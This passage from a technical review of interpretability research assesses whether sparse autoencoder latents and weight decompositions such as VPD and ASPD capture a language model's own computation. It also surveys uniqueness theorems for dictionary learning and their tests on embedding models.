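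Other measurements do show differences. Trained networks have more abstract latents than random ones, and more of their latents recur across seeds. Fully trained SAEs reconstruct activations better than any of the frozen versions, and their lead in probing is clearer when the probes use five latents. These results show that training the network and training the SAE both add something, but not which individual latents the network uses.

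A better statistical test doesn't necessarily show that features belong to the network. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compared 512 very active latents in Pythia-70M with artificial copies that had similar correlations but no link to the labels on a set of film reviews. Only 129 latents, about a quarter, predicted whether a review was positive clearly better than their copies did. But a latent for commas could be a genuine part of the network and still fail this test, because "real" here means useful for judging sentiment.

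### Telling real latents from made-up ones

Heimersheim proposes a more direct test, in which a person sees five real SAE latents and five made-up ones with similar properties and has to say which are real. They may try individual prompts but may not use the dataset. In small models built to study superposition, a person can tell the two apart because the weights visibly fit the feature directions. If a person could also do this in a language model, the latents would have to reflect something about the model and not only the text.

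Two studies come close to this test. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) pushed activations at layer 6 along different directions and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The idea is that predictions should change more along directions the network uses. SAE directions had a larger effect than completely random ones.

That comparison is a weak test, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A fairer control is the difference between two random vectors drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Whether SAE directions had a larger effect than this control depended on the type of SAE and how sparse it was, with sparser SAEs having larger effects. SAEs trained to preserve the model's output did no better than ordinary ones.

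In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) tested combinations of latents by moving real activations at layer 1 towards various targets in 100 small steps and recording when the final layer changed fastest. On average, this was at step 41 for real targets and step 52 for random points with matching mean and covariance. For targets built from latents about as common as the real ones, the average was step 50. When the targets also copied the angles between latents in real activations, it was step 43, close to the real result.

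Small changes to a real activation have little effect on GPT-2's final layer, as if the network were correcting for noise. But the made-up activations, which were built from latents, were much less robust to small changes, even with realistic angles. The latents seem to capture something GPT-2 responds to, but combining them does not fully reproduce the states it normally computes with.

Neither study asked anyone to pick out real latents from a mixed set, and nobody seems to have published the full test. The hard part would be making good fakes. Latents from a soft-frozen SAE would be a natural choice because they score almost as well as real ones on interpretability and editing. A researcher who could still tell the two kinds apart without the dataset would have found something that the usual scores miss.

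## Does decomposing the weights remove the dependence on the method?

Some researchers split a network's weights instead of using SAE latents, because the network computes with its weights and they don't depend on the text that researchers feed to it, as SAE latents partly do. But weights can also be split in more than one way, as the two ways of splitting the identity matrix showed. Researchers therefore need a rule for choosing between splits, and in the main line of work they prefer splits in which only a few pieces matter on any one input.

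### From whole-network components to rank-one pieces

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) starts from the idea that a network shouldn't need all its mechanisms at once. If a network has stored the fact that the sky is blue, some change to its weights should delete that fact without affecting the network on text where it doesn't use the fact. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues treated all the weights as one long vector and looked for components, vectors with the same number of entries, that add up to it. Only a few components should be necessary on any given input, and each should be simple, involving few layers and having low rank.

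For each input, their method used gradients to estimate how much each component contributed to the output. It then kept only the top *k* components and trained them to reproduce the output without the others. The method recovered the known mechanisms in three toy models, including one that computes more functions than it has neurons.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) lists the method's faults. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network. The researcher has to guess *k*, and the method works only for a narrow range of settings. Gradients also often predict the effect of removing a component poorly. The paper's replacement method splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces, trains a function to predict which pieces the network can do without, and checks the predictions by removing random amounts of those pieces.

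Random removal was too lenient for language models, because a deliberate search could find combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces whose removal made the predictions worse than random. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues added such a search to the training and called the resulting method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD.

### How VPD works

VPD expresses each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces uvᵀ and a remainder Δ. Each piece reads along v and writes along u. Training keeps Δ small and always treats it as unimportant.

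A second network, trained alongside the pieces, gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token position. An importance of 1 means that the model needs the piece there. An importance of 0 means that removing any fraction of the piece should leave the output the same. Training tests these predictions by multiplying each piece by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, a piece with g = 0.4 keeps at least 40% of it, and a piece with g = 0 may keep any amount. The model then runs with the masked weights, and the loss measures how far its predictions move from the original ones. The measure is KL divergence, which is 0 when the two sets of predictions are identical.

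Training draws some values of r at random and adjusts others to do as much damage as possible, with three search steps for each training step.

Giving every piece an importance of g = 1 would pass these tests trivially, so a minimality penalty sums gᵖ over all pieces and positions. As the exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, the penalty gets closer to a count of the important pieces.

This penalty still allows one piece to do two unrelated jobs. If two computations write in the same direction, they fit in a single piece, because uv₁ᵀ + uv₂ᵀ = u(v₁ + v₂)ᵀ. Suppose one computation matters at eight positions in a batch and the other at eight different positions. The minimality penalty is 16 whether they share a piece or have separate ones. VPD therefore adds a frequency penalty, which is n log₂(1 + n) for a piece that matters at n positions. This is about 65 for the shared piece and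 51 in total for the two separate ones, so it favors separating them.

The frequency penalty alone would encourage splitting any common piece, whether or not it mixed two computations. The removal tests prevent this.

### Why VPD has no use for a "blue square" piece

In the earlier example of the two-by-two identity matrix, the activations are (1,0) for blue, (0,1) for square and (1,1) for a blue square. An SAE with spare latents will add one for the diagonal direction (1,1). If VPD also added a piece for this direction, ddᵀ with d = (1,1)/√2, to the two axis pieces, the leftover Δ would be −ddᵀ, which keeps the total equal to the identity.

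On (1,1), the diagonal piece gives the right output by itself, but it can't be the only important piece, because every combination of the others would then have to be removable. If Δ is off and both axis pieces are on, the output is (2,2) instead of (1,1), and the loss rises. The two axis pieces without the diagonal pass the test. On (1,0), the second axis piece contributes nothing, so removing any amount of it doesn't change the output.

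Bushnaq and colleagues use the same reasoning to rule out a decomposition that gives each input its own component. It would reproduce every output perfectly when only that input's component was on, but would fail once some of the others were on too.

VPD also takes later layers into account, because it measures the loss at the model's final output. Suppose later layers use only the sum of the two coordinates. The diagonal piece turns (1,0) into (½,½), which has the same sum, so one diagonal piece is enough for every input and VPD should choose it. The SAE's training activations would be unchanged, so it would learn the same latents as before. In this respect, VPD's pieces depend more on what the network does than an SAE's latents do.

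The pieces still depend on the data, even when the weights are the same. Suppose later layers use both coordinates. If one input in five is a blue square, an average of 1.2 pieces must be active per input with the two axis pieces, and 1.8 with the two diagonal ones. If four inputs in five are blue squares, these averages are swapped, and VPD would choose the diagonal pieces.

### Ten thousand pieces or seven thousand?

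Bushnaq and colleagues tested VPD on a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on a public collection of text called the Pile. They split its 24 attention and MLP matrices into 38,912 pieces. Of these, 9,972 were live, meaning their average importance was above one millionth. An average of 205 pieces mattered at each position, or eight to nine per matrix.

They then repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many pieces. The number of live pieces stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction changed little.

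Transcoders trained on the same model served as a comparison. A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input instead of rebuilding the input. A per-layer transcoder writes only to its own layer, while a cross-layer transcoder can also write to later ones. Transcoders with about 4,000 latents and those with about 32,000 both used nearly all their latents. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one close match in the larger one, a sign of splitting. Only 2.7% of the pieces in the smallest VPD run had more than one close match in the largest run.

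The run with 38,912 pieces was also part of the capacity test, so the same decomposition has either 9,972 live pieces or at most about 7,000, depending on the counting rule. The first rule counts pieces whose average importance is above one in a million, and the second counts pieces that activate at least once per million tokens. Taken literally, the second rule should give the higher count. Importance can't exceed 1, so a piece whose average is above one in a million must have some importance on more than one token in a million. The lower count presumably excludes very weak activations. The paper notes that tiny, meaningless activations make it hard to choose a cutoff.

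The flat count is good evidence against splitting, because the rule stays the same at every size. But neither figure measures how many parts the network has. A count that doesn't change with capacity may still change with the penalties. In a theoretical example with 64 separate circuits, the minimality penalty alone doesn't push VPD to find more than eight pieces, each combining eight circuits. Finding all 64 requires the frequency penalty.

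Implementation details also affect which pieces a method finds. The earlier stochastic method sometimes split pieces when the minimality penalty was too high. Changing how the training signal passes through importances of zero largely stopped this.

### A previous-token computation across several heads

The second of this model's four attention layers, layer 1, has six heads. Researchers would normally call head 1 the previous-token head, since it puts about 60% of its attention on the preceding token. VPD attributes this behaviour mainly to one query piece and one key piece, which are spread across several heads.

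The query piece is important on 96.7% of tokens and the key piece on 99.8%. Together they raise attention to nearby tokens, in head 1 and in other heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query piece had no visible effect.

The heads seem to follow the same rule for where to attend but copy different information. The parts of the residual stream they read from overlap no more than random parts would. One possible reason is that several heads can carry more information than one.

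The query piece also works with a key piece that is active on punctuation, line breaks and some common words. Together they direct attention to the most recent boundary in the text, at distances that vary by head. "Previous token" therefore describes the query piece's pairing with a particular key piece, not the query piece alone. Other computations are concentrated in fewer heads. For example, a query piece for verbs such as "is" and "seems" works with key pieces for "it" and "there", mostly in head 3 and less so in head 5.

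VPD's design encourages pieces that span heads. It stacks the heads' query matrices into one matrix before splitting it. If two heads read the same direction v and produce u₁ and u₂ in their own query coordinates, a single piece (u₁, u₂)vᵀ covers both. When both are always active, this piece incurs half the penalty of two separate ones.

It is a fact about the network that several heads read the same direction and that removing it affects them all. The decomposition treats this as one unit, rather than one per head, because of the loss. Even so, Jermyn and colleagues trained a dictionary on another model with a different method, and it also contained many operations spread over several heads.

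### How much do the important pieces explain?

If VPD has found the pieces that matter, the model should work almost as well when only those are on. The table shows the model's loss at predicting text under several kinds of mask, all with Δ removed. The last column shows how far through training the original model was when it had the same loss.

| Pieces left on | Prediction loss | Training compute recovered |
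|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

With only the important pieces, the model predicts text about as well as it did a tenth of the way through training. Inserting an SAE with 16 million latents at one layer of GPT-4 led to a similar result, with performance equivalent to about 10% of training. VPD's task is harder because it replaces every layer, but the comparison is rough because the models are so different.

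The adversarial search results are more worrying. With 20 search steps, removing pieces that VPD had labelled unimportant changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83. The divergence rose to 3.8 with 80 steps, 25 with 160, and 40 with 320. Treating all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary as equally likely would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so a long enough search finds removals that make the model much worse than a blind guess. In practice, only the combinations of unimportant pieces that a short search finds are removable, but the argument against splitting assumed that *any* combination is.

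Bushnaq and colleagues reply that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. Suppose 100 circuits are idle on some input, and each adds noise of size 0.01, positive for 50 of them and negative for the other 50. The noise cancels out, but removing the 50 negative circuits shifts the result by 0.5. A search can therefore do damage by removing circuits that the network isn't really using, so their evaluation requires the search to use the same values of r for every input in a batch.

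This is a reasonable objection, but it means a piece is "unimportant" only relative to a search of a certain strength. The researchers have no principled way to set that strength, but they suggest basing it on the ablations people are likely to make in practice.

A comparison with transcoders gives better evidence that the pieces reflect the model's own computation. The group trained transcoders on the model's final output, which VPD is also trained on, and replaced all four MLP blocks with them. In the conditions they were trained for, the best transcoders raised the prediction loss by 0.18. When errors from earlier layers reached transcoders that had been trained on clean inputs, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. VPD raised it by 0.32 to 0.42 in every condition, so its best result was worse than the transcoders' best, but its accuracy didn't depend on a particular pattern of errors.

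Some pieces still seem to mix two computations. In some decompositions, a piece performed one computation when the incoming vector pointed along v and an unrelated one when it pointed the opposite way, like a neuron whose positive and negative activations have different functions. This mixing was one reason for adding the frequency penalty.

### Do different seeds give the same pieces?

Bushnaq and colleagues also trained VPD from five seeds. For each piece in one run, they found the most similar piece in another and averaged these similarities. They did the same for transcoders.

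| | Average similarity of closest match |
|---|---|
| VPD, reading directions (v) | 0.52 |
| VPD, writing directions (u) | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole pieces (uvᵀ) | 0.28 |
| Untrained VPD, reading directions | 0.13 |
| Untrained VPD, whole pieces | 0.01 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoder, trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoder, usual training | 0.81 |
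| Cross-layer transcoder, usual training | 0.61 |

The figure for whole pieces looks especially low partly because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the similarity of their u vectors times that of their v vectors. Two pieces that matched at 0.7 on both would score only 0.49. But the u and v vectors don't match well on their own either. Their similarity is far above chance but far below that of the latents of normally trained transcoders.

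The transcoders that agree best across seeds also have pieces that split when the transcoder is made larger. VPD finds a stable number of live pieces, but the pieces themselves vary. As with SAEs, average stability can hide a mixture of stable and unstable pieces.

Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much to conclude from these results. They think a network may have a whole space of equally good decompositions, all faithful to how it computes. In that case, better training wouldn't lead to a single answer. Alternatively, training may be stopping at different imperfect solutions. We can't tell from the similarity scores which explanation is right.

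Agreement is much better when the goal is narrower. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposed only what the same four-layer model needs for a chosen set of inputs and left everything else in Δ. Sharkey also worked on VPD, so this isn't an independent test. The smallest target was two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which the model completes with "np" and "pd". Two runs with different seeds found very similar reading directions. The writing directions also mostly agreed, though less well in the query and key matrices.

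They also decomposed the model for each prompt separately. Of the 77 parts in the joint decomposition, 69 strongly matched a part in at least one single-prompt decomposition. This is good evidence that the method can find the same parts repeatedly, at least for two short, memorized completions.

Even when the target is only two prompts, the pieces found depend on what other text is used in training. In a larger 12-layer model, training on the two prompts alone gave pieces that reproduced the completions, but removing them badly disrupted the model's predictions on unrelated text. Adding ordinary text to the training fixed this. The two prompts don't determine the pieces in directions the prompts never use, so other text is needed to do so.

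The most convincing result is an edit to the 12-layer model, in which Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the writing directions within two pairs of pieces and adjusted their strengths to match. The model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The training doesn't optimize for swaps, and they tried only these two pairs, so the edit tested a prediction about how the model works.

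Decomposing the weights for a broader target, all the CSS code in the Pile, produced 1,638 pieces and used about 7% of the compute of the full decomposition. A model with only those pieces behaved much like the original on CSS and failed on other languages. But if a model has several redundant mechanisms for a task, the decomposition may keep one and leave the others in Δ. The pieces also describe only how the weights act on the target inputs, so they may differ from those of a full decomposition.

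### What the researcher still chooses

VPD removes the need to choose an exact number of units, but many other choices remain.

| Choice | In the main VPD run | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Rank of each piece | One | Computations with several dimensions become several pieces |
| Minimality penalty | 0.0002 | Too high gives poor reconstruction; too low leaves too many pieces active |
| Frequency penalty | 0.0001 | Too low gives fewer pieces that mix computations |
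| Masks | Random, plus three search steps per training step | How robustly unimportant pieces must be removable |
| Clustering weight | Not carefully tuned | Which pieces count as one component |

The design of the network that predicts importance is also a choice. In the main run, this network had eight layers, each 2,048 dimensions wide, and roughly 540 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model being decomposed. It also reads tokens after the current position, which the model can't do. It affects the output only through the masks, but it determines which pieces count as in use.

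Clustering matters because a rank-one piece belongs to a single matrix, while a full mechanism may need several dimensions or several matrices. Bushnaq and colleagues merge pieces when doing so shortens a description of which components are active. For two equally common pieces, the merge happens if

α < (q / (1 − q)) × log₂(k) / 2

where q is how often one piece is important when the other is, k is the number of components, and α is a weight that the researcher sets. With 10,000 components, α = 5 merges two pieces that coincide more than 43% of the time, while α = 20 requires 75%. The method also considers only pieces that are important at the same token position. It could therefore miss an induction head, whose query and key pieces may never be important at the same position.

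The group rarely used clustering, because most single pieces were already easy to interpret. But the unclustered pieces are not yet a list of mechanisms, and turning them into one depends on α.

### Other rules for splitting weights, and an outside test

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits weights by a different rule, looking for units with few reading and writing connections, in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B. One version uses only the weights, which removes the dependence on data.

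However, if we count connections as nonzero matrix entries, their sparsity depends on the coordinates. Rotating the residual stream would make the connections dense without changing what the network does. VPD depends less on the choice of coordinates. If we replace a query matrix W by RW and adjust the key matrix to compensate, each query piece uvᵀ becomes (Ru)vᵀ. Every mask then has the same effect on the output as before, and only the penalty on Δ changes.

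*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) tested VPD on larger models, splitting one matrix in each. (Cao also worked on the tree SAE.) A judge model saw four passages on which a piece was active and one on which it wasn't, and had to pick the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. In the original VPD paper, pieces did about as well on this kind of test as normally trained transcoder latents, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1.

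| | GPT-2 Small | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| VPD, only importances above 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

VPD was close to chance on the two larger models. In a separate editing test, removing the VPD pieces most closely linked to a feature was no more precise than removing random pieces.

The group developed ASPD itself, so this isn't a neutral comparison. It also set VPD's minimality penalty to a twentieth of the original value, and Bushnaq and colleagues describe this penalty as one of the most sensitive settings. A different value may be right when splitting only one matrix, though, and adjusting the penalty to match the other methods' sparsity didn't help. The results give reason to doubt that VPD scales easily, but they don't show whether larger models lack such pieces or the training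 failed to find them.

Cao and colleagues argue that a weight matrix has many possible decompositions and that activations should narrow them down. Their method, ASPD, learns one sparse code for each token. Like the code in an SAE, it reconstructs the residual stream, but it also switches rank-one pieces of the weights on and off. This ties each piece to a latent, but it brings back choices that an SAE requires, such as how many latents to have and how many can be active (here an average of 32).

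ASPD also drops two of VPD's requirements, that the pieces add up to the original weights and that unimportant pieces can be removed in any combination. These requirements tie VPD's pieces to the original weights, but adding either one to a transcoder mostly lowered its interpretability scores. The group notes that a transcoder trained on a single matrix is already a weight decomposition of this looser kind, with each latent's encoder direction as v and its decoder direction as u. Calling the units pieces of the weights therefore doesn't make them less dependent on the method.

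## Under what conditions is a decomposition unique?

Most of the evidence so far counts against a single correct list of units, because different dictionary sizes, seeds and penalties give different lists. The best counterargument is mathematical. Under certain conditions, only one set of directions can rebuild the data with few active units, so every method that succeeds must find the same set. If a network's activations met those conditions, there would be a single correct list, and SAEs would disagree only because their training had failed to find it.

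### Why sparsity can fix the directions

A decomposition is never unique if there is no limit on the number of active units. In three dimensions, for example, any three linearly independent directions can be combined to produce every vector.

Suppose a network has three features with perpendicular directions a, b and c, and exactly two of them are present on each input, in varying strengths. The activations then lie on three planes, like the floor and two walls that meet in the corner of a room. Each feature's direction lies along the edge where two of the planes meet, so the data determine the directions.

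Suppose we rotate a and b by 45 degrees within the floor, to u = (1,1,0)/√2 and v = (1,−1,0)/√2, and keep c. Points on the floor still need only u and v. But the point (1,0,1), which lies on a wall, equals u/√2 + v/√2 + c, so it needs three active units. This exceeds the limit of two, which rules out the rotated set. If all the data lay on the floor, u and v would work as well as a and b.

The same idea can work with more features than dimensions, as long as the directions are different enough. One measure of this is the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) gives the basic result that if a vector can be rebuilt with fewer active latents than half the spark, no other way of rebuilding it uses as few. For example, a dictionary with latents for blue (1,0), square (0,1) and blue square (1,1)/√2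 has a spark of 3. A description with one active latent is therefore the only one that sparse, but a description with two need not be. The vector (2,1) is 2 of blue plus 1 of square, or 1 of blue plus √2 of blue square.

That result assumes a known dictionary. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the dictionary itself can be unique, apart from the order and scale of its directions. The simplest case has one active unit per input. Suppose there is one activation along each of *m* directions, no two of them parallel, and another dictionary with *m* latents also uses one latent per activation. Activations that aren't parallel can't share a latent, so each of the *m* latents must lie along one of the original directions. When more units are active, the proof compares planes or higher-dimensional spaces, as in the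 corner of the room.

These proofs assume an enormous amount of data. One version assumes *k* + 1 random samples of every possible combination of *k* features. With 4,096 features and 32 active, there are about 10⁸⁰ combinations. No real dataset comes close to that size, though much less data might also be sufficient.

Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) showed in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that the result does not require every combination to occur and still holds with a small amount of noise. Their main requirement is that the combinations containing a given feature share no other feature. The three colours and three shapes meet this requirement because each colour occurs with every shape. Blue, for example, is the only feature shared by all the combinations that contain it. If the strengths of colour and shape vary independently, the six original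 latents are the only six that can rebuild all the activations with two active at a time. The nine combination latents did better earlier only because every colour and shape had a fixed strength, which made all blue squares identical.

Spare latents weaken the guarantee. With seven latents, the theorem ensures that at least four match the original six. With eight, it ensures at least two matches, and with nine it gives no guarantee. Counting gives a stronger guarantee for this example. Each of the nine combinations fills a plane, which takes two latents to cover, and only the original six directions lie in more than one plane. A dictionary of nine must therefore include at least five of the original directions, but a dictionary of 18, with two latents for each combination, need not include any of them.

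### A theory of atoms

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, apply this reasoning to language models. They start from the postulate

f(x) = A z(x)

where f(x) is the model's representation of a text x. The matrix A has M columns of length one, which are the directions of the atoms. The entries of z(x) are the atoms' strengths, which are never negative, and at most K of them are nonzero. No small group of directions may nearly cancel out: for some fixed γ > 0, ‖Av‖ must be at least γ‖v‖ for every v with up to 2K nonzero entries.

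Another assumption is that every combination of K atoms occurs, with strengths so varied that the activations for each combination don't all lie in a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. If K is 2, for example, the activations for each pair of atoms can't all lie on a finite number of lines.

Their first theorem compares the atoms with any dictionary that rebuilds f(x) exactly and avoids near-cancellation. If such a dictionary has M latents with at most K active on each input, its latents must be the atoms in some order. Any exact dictionary needs at least K active latents on some input, and one with fewer than M latents needs at least 2K. AI completed the proofs, and the proof checker Lean verified them.

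The proof of the last part links each atom to the latents that the smaller dictionary needs to rebuild it. If every group of atoms is linked to at least as many latents as it contains atoms, then each atom can be matched to a different latent, so the dictionary can't be smaller. Peng and colleagues show that this condition would have to hold if fewer than 2K latents were active.

For almost every choice of directions, a second bound grows with the share of latents removed, and it can be much higher than 2K. If the smaller dictionary still has more latents than the space has dimensions (*d*), it needs at least

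1 + (*d* − 1) × (share of latents removed)

active latents on some input. In 3,072 dimensions, removing 10% of the latents means having at least 309 active.

The theorem doesn't cover larger dictionaries with K or more active latents. Adding a spare direction to the atoms produces such a dictionary, so a researcher who doesn't know M can't rely on uniqueness alone. The theorem also limits the maximum number of latents active on any input, whereas many SAEs minimize an average. Finally, it assumes that the atoms exist. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this and add that one could take such a strong conclusion as evidence against the postulate.

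### Which atoms a small dictionary finds

Real SAEs may have far fewer latents than there are atoms, and they never reconstruct activations exactly. The second theorem, which the paper calls the recovery principle, deals with both problems. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond the *m* most common. A dictionary of size *m* whose error is within a constant factor of the best possible will recover atom i if

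pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

where C doesn't depend on the dictionary's size. As a dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, so the atoms that meet this condition form a growing list that starts with the most common.

Atoms are guaranteed to be recovered only if the dictionary has the right sparsity, K, each atom sometimes occurs without any given other atom, and the atoms' strengths vary over a continuous range. Even then, the guarantee is weak. If the frequency of the i-th most common atom is proportional to 1/i², the number of atoms sure to be recovered grows only as the square root of the dictionary size, so doubling that number requires a dictionary four times as large. SAEs trained on artificial data recovered many more atoms than the guarantee covers.

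A third theorem extends the principle to hierarchies, in which a child such as "labrador" occurs only with its parent, "dog". It assumes that each parent has two children and that exactly one of them is active whenever the parent is. The activations for the two children fill two sets of planes that meet along the parent's direction, so the data fix that direction but not the child's. If "dog" has direction a and strength s, and "labrador" has direction b and strength t, then

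s a + t b = (s + λt) a + t (b − λa)

For any λ above zero, the right-hand side uses two latents that are active on the same inputs as before. The theorem therefore determines when each latent is active, but it does not determine every latent's direction.

Setting λ = −1 gives feature absorption. The first latent's strength becomes s − t, which is zero when parent and child are equally strong, as they were for "starts with S" and "short". Peng and colleagues rule out λ = −1 by assuming that a child is sometimes stronger than its parent, since s − t would then be negative. The promise that large SAEs recover both parent and child depends on this assumption, and it is not known whether features in real networks satisfy it.

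### Three tests on embedding models

The theory predicts that many latents in a small SAE will reappear in every larger one, that SAEs trained on different text will share latents, and that large SAEs will have latents for both parents and children. Peng and colleagues tested these predictions on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one vector, which lets software such as a search engine compare texts. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million of these vectors, and raised the number of active latents from 32 in the smallest SAEs to 128 in the largest.

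In the SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger SAEs. More common latents were more likely to persist, as the theory predicts. In dictionaries with at least 16,384 latents, a randomly chosen persistent latent was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one 80–92% of the time.

To test the second prediction, they trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on five collections of text. Between 26% and 59% of latents matched across each pair of collections, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. Principal component analysis is a fairly easy baseline to beat, because its components can rotate freely when the data vary about equally in several directions. Only two of the ten pairs, including the collections with and without Wikipedia, had no datasets in common.

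The third test used three hierarchies of categories with known answers: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the classification of species. For each category, the researchers chose the best latent on half of the data and measured its accuracy on the rest. At every level of each hierarchy, one of the two largest SAEs had the highest average accuracy.

Some parents also disappeared at middle sizes and returned at larger ones. With 512 latents, the best latent for words starting with "a" was active on 88–99% of the words starting with "ab", "ap" or "as". With 2,048 latents, the best one was active on only 24–39% of them, and with 131,072, on 93–98%. Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", latents that mix several atoms. With one latent for pets, an SAE learns a blend of "pet", "cat" and "dog". With two, it learns "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog",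 so no single latent is active on every pet. With three, it can learn the atoms separately.

However, the dip disappeared when they gave the smaller SAEs 128 active latents too. Peng and colleagues recognise that the number of active latents seems to matter more than the size of the dictionary. This fits the theory, which requires the right sparsity, but it also means a researcher can make a parent feature vanish or return by changing that number. Nobody knows the right value of K for a real model, or whether one value suits every text.

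### Does persistence reveal atoms?

The researchers also retrained three of the Gemini SAEs from new seeds, and separately retrained the same three sizes with 128 active latents.

| Latents | Match in a second seed | Match in every larger SAE | Number of larger SAEs | Match in every larger SAE, with 128 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 8 | 43.2% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 5 | 58.7% |
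| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 2 | 39.3% |

The number of latents that match across seeds rises with dictionary size, from 470 to 17,856, even though their share falls. This is consistent with the recovery principle, which covers only the common atoms, so the rest of the dictionary can vary. But at 32,768 latents, almost half of the dictionary has no match in a second run on the same data. A larger SAE may contain more atoms and many more latents that aren't atoms.

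In the smallest dictionary, at least 32% of latents match across seeds but have no match in at least one larger SAE. We would expect molecules to depend on dictionary size in this way, so agreement between seeds is poor evidence that a latent is an atom.

Persistence is better evidence, but the threshold is lenient. An equal mixture of two atoms can count as a match for either, as "blue square" did for "blue" and "square". A latent's direction can also persist while its meaning changes. At 2,048 latents, the "a" latent missed most "ab" words but still pointed almost entirely along the "a" direction from the largest SAE. When the researchers compared activity instead of directions, 59.7% of the Gemini latents and 66.4% of the Nemotron latents persisted from size 4,096. In artificial data with known atoms, the right sparsity and no hierarchies, the share was 94–96% at a stricter threshold.

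Calling small-SAE latents molecules doesn't settle which latents are basic either. Peng and colleagues used latents from their largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, and rebuilt a "transform" latent from the 4,096-latent SAE out of 17 of them, including ones for the Transformers films and electrical transformers. Leask and colleagues' meta-SAEs did the reverse, splitting latents from a large dictionary into parts that resemble latents from a small one. If each dictionary can be written in terms of the other, dividing a latent doesn't show that its parts are atoms.

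The text might also explain the persistence. Many of the latents represent topics, such as cheddar or John Coltrane, and any good summary of the same texts might keep including them. The researchers did not repeat the test on a network with random weights or on simple word counts, which would show how much persistence comes from the text alone. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in the largest Gemini SAE closely matched a Nemotron latent in activity. The researchers suggest that different models may share the same atoms, but the latents could also match because both models processed the same texts.

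Finally, the experiments used an embedding model's output vector, not the internal layers of a model that generates text. No later layer takes that vector as input, so ablation can't test whether the network computes with the atoms. Even exact uniqueness wouldn't answer this question, because the theorems use only the activations.

### Stable directions, unstable strengths

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) presents a theorem on when two training runs must nearly agree, without assuming that the data have true atoms. The theorem requires both SAEs to have low reconstruction error and sufficiently varied strengths. It also requires the latents active on any two inputs, taken together, to point in nearly perpendicular directions. This last condition is easier to satisfy than one on every possible combination of latents, and researchers can estimate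 it from data. Under these conditions, the two SAEs have nearly the same directions and strengths, and the difference shrinks to zero as the reconstruction error does.

They also prove that agreement on directions doesn't guarantee a unique decomposition, because some dictionaries allow several descriptions of the same input. For example, two SAEs could share the dictionary with blue, square and blue square and still describe (2,1) differently.

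They compared an ordinary TopK SAE with three modified versions. AbsTopK also allows negative strengths, iSAE adds a penalty on overlapping directions, and iSAE-ME keeps that penalty and refines its strengths in five steps. In the table, "directions" is the average similarity of matched latents in two runs. "Active latents" is the overlap between the sets of latents active in each run on the same input, where 1 means the sets are identical.

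| | Artificial data, directions | Artificial data, active latents | Pythia-160M, directions | Pythia-160M, active latents | Pythia-160M, error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.166 |
| AbsTopK | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.177 |
| iSAE | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.179 |
| iSAE-ME | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.148 |

On artificial data with random directions, iSAE-ME's results were almost perfectly reproducible. On Pythia-160M, a real language model, it had the lowest error but the least agreement between runs. Nelson and colleagues attribute the low agreement to the difficulty of training iSAE-ME. It might also be that the activations don't meet the theorem's conditions, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

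### Features that break the conditions

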